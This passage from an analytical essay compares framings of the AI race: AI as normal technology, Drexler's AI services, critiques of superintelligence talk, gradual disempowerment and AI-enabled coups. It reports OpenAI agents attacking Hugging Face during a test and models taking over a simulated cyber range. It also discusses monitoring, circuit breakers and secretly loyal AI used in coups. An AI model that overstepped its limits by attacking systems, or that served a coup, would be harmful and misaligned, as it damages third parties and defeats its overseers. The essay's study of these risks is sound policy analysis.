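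So far the attempts have achieved little. The bill would limit what companies may build, but it has not passed. The agreements with China provide for talks, a way to report accidents and human involvement in major military decisions. America's chip rules have legal force, but they slow only China. Tsinghua CISS (2025) had already observed a year earlier that experts at one conference after another sign declarations about shared risks and then "watch the world return to fierce competition".

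Bessent's remark about dangerous Chinese models shows that the older reasoning persists alongside the new agreements. He was talking about cyberattacks rather than extinction, but he assumed that AI is safer in American hands and concluded that America must stay ahead. An official who thought no country could control a superintelligence would not have reached that conclusion.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they agree to limit what their own companies may build and let each other check, that would be much stronger evidence that fear can restrain a race than anything they have signed so far.

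## Framings that ask a different question

People who want to ban superintelligence still treat it as the main thing to decide about AI. Other critics start with different questions. Nielsen asks how a civilization can supply enough safety. Four more groups of writers ask how AI will spread, how people should organise it, who gains from talk of superintelligence, and who will hold power once AI does most of the work.

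### AI as a normal technology

The best-known alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades. They ask how AI will spread through the economy and how institutions can cope with it, and they reject the assumption that one superintelligent system will suddenly settle the outcome.

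In their account, researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, people use the products, and organisations rebuild themselves around them. The last stage takes longest. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric generator. The benefits took about forty years to appear because factories first had to change their layout, training and management. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

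AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in those tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure it uses its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining that power. They want operators to give each system only the access it needs, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of this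 kind of control.

### Why policy for superintelligence might backfire

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that nonproliferation makes the world more dangerous if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The paper uses the term for letting as few people as possible build a superintelligence, which seems sensible if one could kill everyone. Governments could do this by licensing developers, restricting chips and forbidding the release of open models.

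Enforcement is difficult because many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost of training keeps falling. If governments succeed anyway, a few companies will supply the models that everyone else depends on, and one flaw could affect thousands of services, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Those companies may then let their models make safety decisions centrally. That requires giving the models more autonomy and more personal data, which could help create the kind of powerful system the policy was meant to contain.

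Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A company can train a model to refuse to write fraudulent emails, but a fraudster's request for a persuasive email looks the same as a marketer's. Email filters and secure browsers protect people regardless of who wrote the email. Early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would help whether or not superintelligence is coming. Resilience also includes open models and competing regulators, which Narayanan and Kapoor admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They see no compromise that works well in both cases, because preparing for superintelligence calls for concentrating control of AI, while resilience calls for spreading it.

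"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle it. The paper compares it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because astronomers could watch the asteroid from a safe distance, whereas we might learn that misalignment can be catastrophic only when it causes a catastrophe.

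If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there is much less reason to race. A few months' lead in the laboratory matters little when the economy needs decades to absorb an invention, and a country gains more from using AI well than from inventing it. If a country is careless, most of the harm from its accidents also falls on the country itself. They point out that states raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. Among companies, caution can even be a competitive advantage. Waymo, which had a strong safety culture, took the lead in self-driving cars, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. But their essay leaves out military AI, where the fear of a rival's decisive advantage is strongest.

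### How the normal view fared in 2026

In May 2026 the two men answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the economy but thought the risks of AI abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they grant that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse, since an attacker can use a new model at once. But they argue that rivals match the best models within months, so restrictions provide only a short delay, which governments should use to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids. They also concede that the American government is bad at this kind of work.

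In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the theory holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that builds its own successors. Even that would not produce cures immediately, he argued, because a new medical treatment often needs ten to fifteen years of clinical trials. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will gather evidence on self-improving AI and on how fast AI spreads. They now write that resilience "must become central" and that alignment is only one part of the defence.

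The economy has mostly behaved as they predicted. The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, and he calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

Narayanan's view of AI creativity has held up less well. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to finding the surprising connections behind great discoveries. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The result fits Narayanan's claim that AI does best where a computer can check the answer, since a computer can check a proof.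 But he had also called creativity the clearest example of something nobody can check, which no longer looks right in mathematics.

His exception for self-improvement may matter sooner than he expected. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR (2026) calculated that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. This calculation doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration, and faster research may not lead to faster adoption.

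The break-ins of 2026 are harder to fit into the theory. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a system must prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. In their example, people would immediately shut down and redesign a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly. OpenAI did halt some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as their argument implies it would. But the agents did real damage while they were still being tested, before anyone had trusted them with anything important.

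AI systems are also quickly getting better at such attacks. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models took over its hardest simulated network in every completed run, though nobody was defending it. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April. This progress makes resilience more urgent, but it also makes the few months that restrictions can gain more valuable than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

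*AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, disputes the theory that AI is a normal technology. It argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI may not continue to behave like earlier technologies, because unlike electricity, it could help design better versions of itself. Rejecting the word "normal" may not calm the race, however, since the post concludes that America and the West must keep control over the technology's direction.

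Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. The education writer Audrey Watters (2026) later objected to the word in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, accepts that AI will reach superintelligent ability but rejects the assumption that this ability must belong to a single entity with aims of its own.

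*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, describes "comprehensive AI services", in which one system translates, another designs circuits, and others develop new services when people want them. AI research can speed up as these systems take over more of its tasks, without any one system rewriting itself. Together the services could do everything people expect of a superintelligence.

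Drexler (2026), in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, brings together two years of essays on the idea. He wants people to ask what they should do with AI, instead of what "it" will do with them. Organisations already complete projects that no single member fully understands, such as sending a spacecraft to the Moon, and he would organise AI in much the same way:

1. Several competing systems propose plans.
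2. Other systems criticise the plans, and people choose one.
3. Specialised systems carry out tasks with fixed limits, budgets and deadlines.
4. Monitoring systems report problems, and people revise the plan.

Drexler argues that a system with a limited task has no reason to seek unlimited resources, since doing the job well means using as little as possible. Animals evolved to preserve themselves because those that failed to do so left no descendants. Developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks, so he sees no reason why a capable model must care about its own survival. And if critics and monitors have opposing jobs, nobody needs to trust every component. Policy would therefore focus on how people combine AI systems and who has authority over each step.

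He gives two reasons why this should weaken the motive to race. First, no country can know what rivals have developed in secret or how a conflict between AI systems would end, so none can be confident of winning. Second, if AI could make the world a thousand times richer, the difference between getting half of the total and 90 percent of it matters less than the danger of losing the whole gain.

A footnote says that this assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount. Some arithmetic shows how it works. Suppose two sides each own half the world's resources, and AI multiplies the total by G. Sharing the gain equally is worth ln G to each. A side that could race and be certain of ending up with 90 percent would get ln G + ln 1.8, which is only 0.59 more, however large G is. If a catastrophe would leave that side no better off than today, racing is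 worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is below

0.59 / (ln G + 0.59)

The limit is 46 percent if AI doubles the world's resources and 8 percent if it multiplies them by a thousand. A side that has only an even chance of winning 90 percent of those resources, and would otherwise get 10 percent, should not race at all.

The argument can persuade people who want to be rich, but it does little to persuade an official who wants more power than a rival, because growth can't give both sides more than half of the power. Drexler acknowledges that abundance "doesn't address security", since a rival could turn its new wealth into weapons. He therefore wants countries to build defences on a large scale and to let each other verify specific facts without revealing all their secrets. Analysts could prepare these plans now, while their governments are still competing, so that the plans are ready when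 leaders change their minds.

Customers will pay more for a system that finishes the job than for one that waits for approval. Gwern Branwen made this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), adding that a system that chooses its own actions can learn faster. A company that keeps people in charge of every plan may therefore lose business to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor call the wish to let AI complete larger tasks on its own an "ever-present temptation". They expect the errors of poorly controlled AI to discourage companies from doing this, but that will happen only if the errors cost a company more than supervision does.

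The attack on Hugging Face also challenges Drexler's claim about limited tasks. The agents were taking a test, which is about as limited as a task can be, yet hundreds took part in the attack. Drexler could answer that the agents lacked the opposing roles and varied training he recommends. But he also recommends restricting communication between systems, and OpenAI thought it had done that.

### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

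James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, asks who benefits when the public believes that superintelligence is coming. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, he answers that the people building it do. He argues that executives make themselves indispensable by warning of extinction, justify almost any amount of spending by racing, and keep everyone else out of the decision by claiming to be uniquely responsible. He recognises the argument for building first and regards it as a bid for power.

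O'Sullivan rejects the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Since the mid-twentieth century, he writes, experts have kept promising human-level AI in a couple of decades, which is near enough to justify investment but far enough away to postpone accountability. A forecast that is convenient for a company can still be correct, and the complaint was stronger before AI began proving famous conjectures.

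His best evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest funder, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the aim was never to save humanity, only to make a profit. The episode shows that a board with the duty to restrain the company could not do so once investors and staff objected, but it doesn't show that Altman's warnings were insincere. His private emails from 2015 suggest that they were sincere.

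AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* likewise argues that companies have made AGI central to their pitch to investors. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, goes further and calls AGI an illusion. His article *Artificial General Intelligence* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) argues that the idea distorts the governance of digital technology and distracts from it. He finds three mistakes in the idea: a confused notion of "general" intelligence, the belief that machines have human-like desires, and the belief that a machine that calculates well enough can do anything in the physical world. His objection to the third is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power. His point about desires is less useful, because AI agents that break into a company do the same harm whether or not they want anything.

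*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written for the research and campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, criticises the arithmetic behind the warnings. If one counts all future generations, even a 1 percent chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive today, so violations of their rights hardly count. Loi and colleagues object that the 1 percent is somebody's opinion, and they think the calculation neglects dangers that develop in many steps. Violations of human rights can weaken democracy, a weak democracy finds it harder to cooperate with other countries, and countries that can't cooperate can't deal with threats to everyone.

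This is a fair criticism of some philosophers, but the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on counting future generations. A 1 percent chance of killing everybody now alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Anyone who doubts the 1 percent figure has to explain why the right number is much smaller.

All these critics want rules for the AI that people already use. Loi and colleagues are developing ways to assess how a system affects fundamental rights. O'Sullivan wants citizens' assemblies to have real authority over uses such as predictive policing, some computing power to be publicly or cooperatively owned, and developers to prove a system is safe before releasing it. His working examples are the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada and Te Mana Raraunga in New Zealand, which treat data as something a community owns and must agree to share.

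If the public stopped believing that only certain companies can be trusted with superintelligence, those companies would lose an excuse for racing and might lose some investors. But if O'Sullivan is right that the race is really about profit, their main reason for racing would remain.

People who fear superintelligence reply, as Krueger did, that the worry is much older than the companies. O'Sullivan himself traces the idea to John von Neumann in the 1950s, so he can't accuse the companies of inventing the worry, though he can still accuse them of exploiting it.

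O'Sullivan's account of regulation is harder to defend. He says the story helps companies avoid rules, but he also complains that President Biden's executive order on AI put its firmest obligations on the developers of the largest models. If those developers had invented the danger to escape regulation, the plan would have failed in this case. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also found little support, at least among ordinary readers, for his claim that talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms.

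### Who holds power when AI does the work

Nielsen's warning that control of a superintelligence is not the same as safety leads to a question about power. If every AI system does exactly what its owner wants, who will be able to influence what happens next?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any sudden takeover. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can replace people in all these roles, the institutions can keep running with little regard for what people want.

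A perfectly obedient system could bring this about in steps that each look reasonable:

1. A company replaces most of its staff with AI, because competitors that have done so charge less.
2. Wages shrink, so the government comes to rely on taxes from a few AI companies.
3. The government replaces clerks, police officers and soldiers too, which saves money.
4. Citizens who dislike its policies can still vote and protest, but they can no longer strike, and no official or soldier is left to refuse an order.
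5. Politicians and executives who ignore their AI advisers fall behind those who don't, so people approve more and more decisions that they no longer understand.

In this scenario, most people have lost the means of making a government or company listen to them, even though no machine has disobeyed anyone. Eventually even those formally in charge may be unable to change course. Similarly, rulers of states that live on oil revenue don't need their citizens' taxes and often listen to them less. Changes in one area also make changes in another more likely. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on influencing laws, which can then make it easier to do without workers.

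Power could also shift much faster. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group might use AI to seize control of a country. Today the leader of a coup needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they may refuse. AI systems that replaced them could be loyal to one person, either openly or because someone secretly trained them to be. A few people at a company or in a government might also have sole access to the systems that are best at planning, hacking and designing weapons. In each case, better alignment with the person giving orders makes the coup more likely to succeed.

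Both papers reject the assumption that a safe superintelligence is one that obeys. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have over institutions, and they want governments to keep important decisions under human control. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems that refuse to help with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and rules that stop any one person from using the most capable systems alone. They would also share those capabilities among several parties so that each can check the others.

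These remedies conflict with efforts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. If ten organisations have a powerful model, it is harder for any one of them to dominate, but someone could steal the model from any of the ten.

Asking who would control superintelligence doesn't clearly slow a race, and it helped start one when OpenAI was founded. Someone who learns that the winner could rule everybody may decide that nobody should win, or that someone they trust should. Competition also makes the slower danger hard to avoid, because a company or country that keeps people in important jobs may lose to one that replaces them with AI. Only a rule that binds all the competitors removes that pressure.

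Sceptics can fairly ask why people would let this happen if their AI systems served them. An obedient adviser could warn voters that they were losing influence, and voters could then tax the AI companies, share out the proceeds and protect their own rights while they still had the power. Kulveit and colleagues need to show that competition would stop voters from acting in time. People also have more leverage at present than the theory's gloomier readers suppose. Narayanan points out that the number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted a decade ago that they would soon be almost extinct, and that the number of human translators has stayed fairly steady. If adoption is as slow as he expects, voters have decades to respond. Slow adoption offers less protection against a coup, which doesn't require AI to transform the whole economy.

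### Races without superintelligence

| Framing | Question | Rejected assumption | Policy | Effect on the race | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | How will AI spread, and can institutions cope? | One system suddenly settles everything | Resilience | A short lead is worth less | Gradual effects now don't rule out a sudden change later |
| AI services | What should people do with AI's abilities? | Superintelligence is a single entity with its own aims | Limited tasks, verification and defence | Sharing a huge gain beats gambling on it | Markets reward autonomous agents |
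| Whose interests? | Who gains from the talk? | Superintelligence is inevitable | Rights and democratic control | Companies lose an excuse, but not the profit | The worry is older than the companies |
| Who holds power? | Will people still have influence? | An obedient AI is a safe one | Shared control and human decisions | Could slow it or start another | People with loyal AI could protect themselves |

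Companies can race without anyone mentioning superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology* lists American industries in which competitors cut safety to save money, including steamboats in the nineteenth century and clothing factories and aviation in the early twentieth. Markets failed in these industries for much the same reasons Nielsen gives, until regulators made companies bear the cost of the harm.

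Regulators can do this more easily when they can trace the harm to one company, as they usually can after a car crash. Social media companies also raced, with TikTok pushing its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms. But researchers still disagree about how much harm those algorithms do, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

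A contest between countries, such as the one for customers that David Sacks wanted America to win, is also hard to end because no regulator has authority over both sides. The American government could end the race between steamboat companies because they all had to obey its laws, but Chinese AI companies don't have to.
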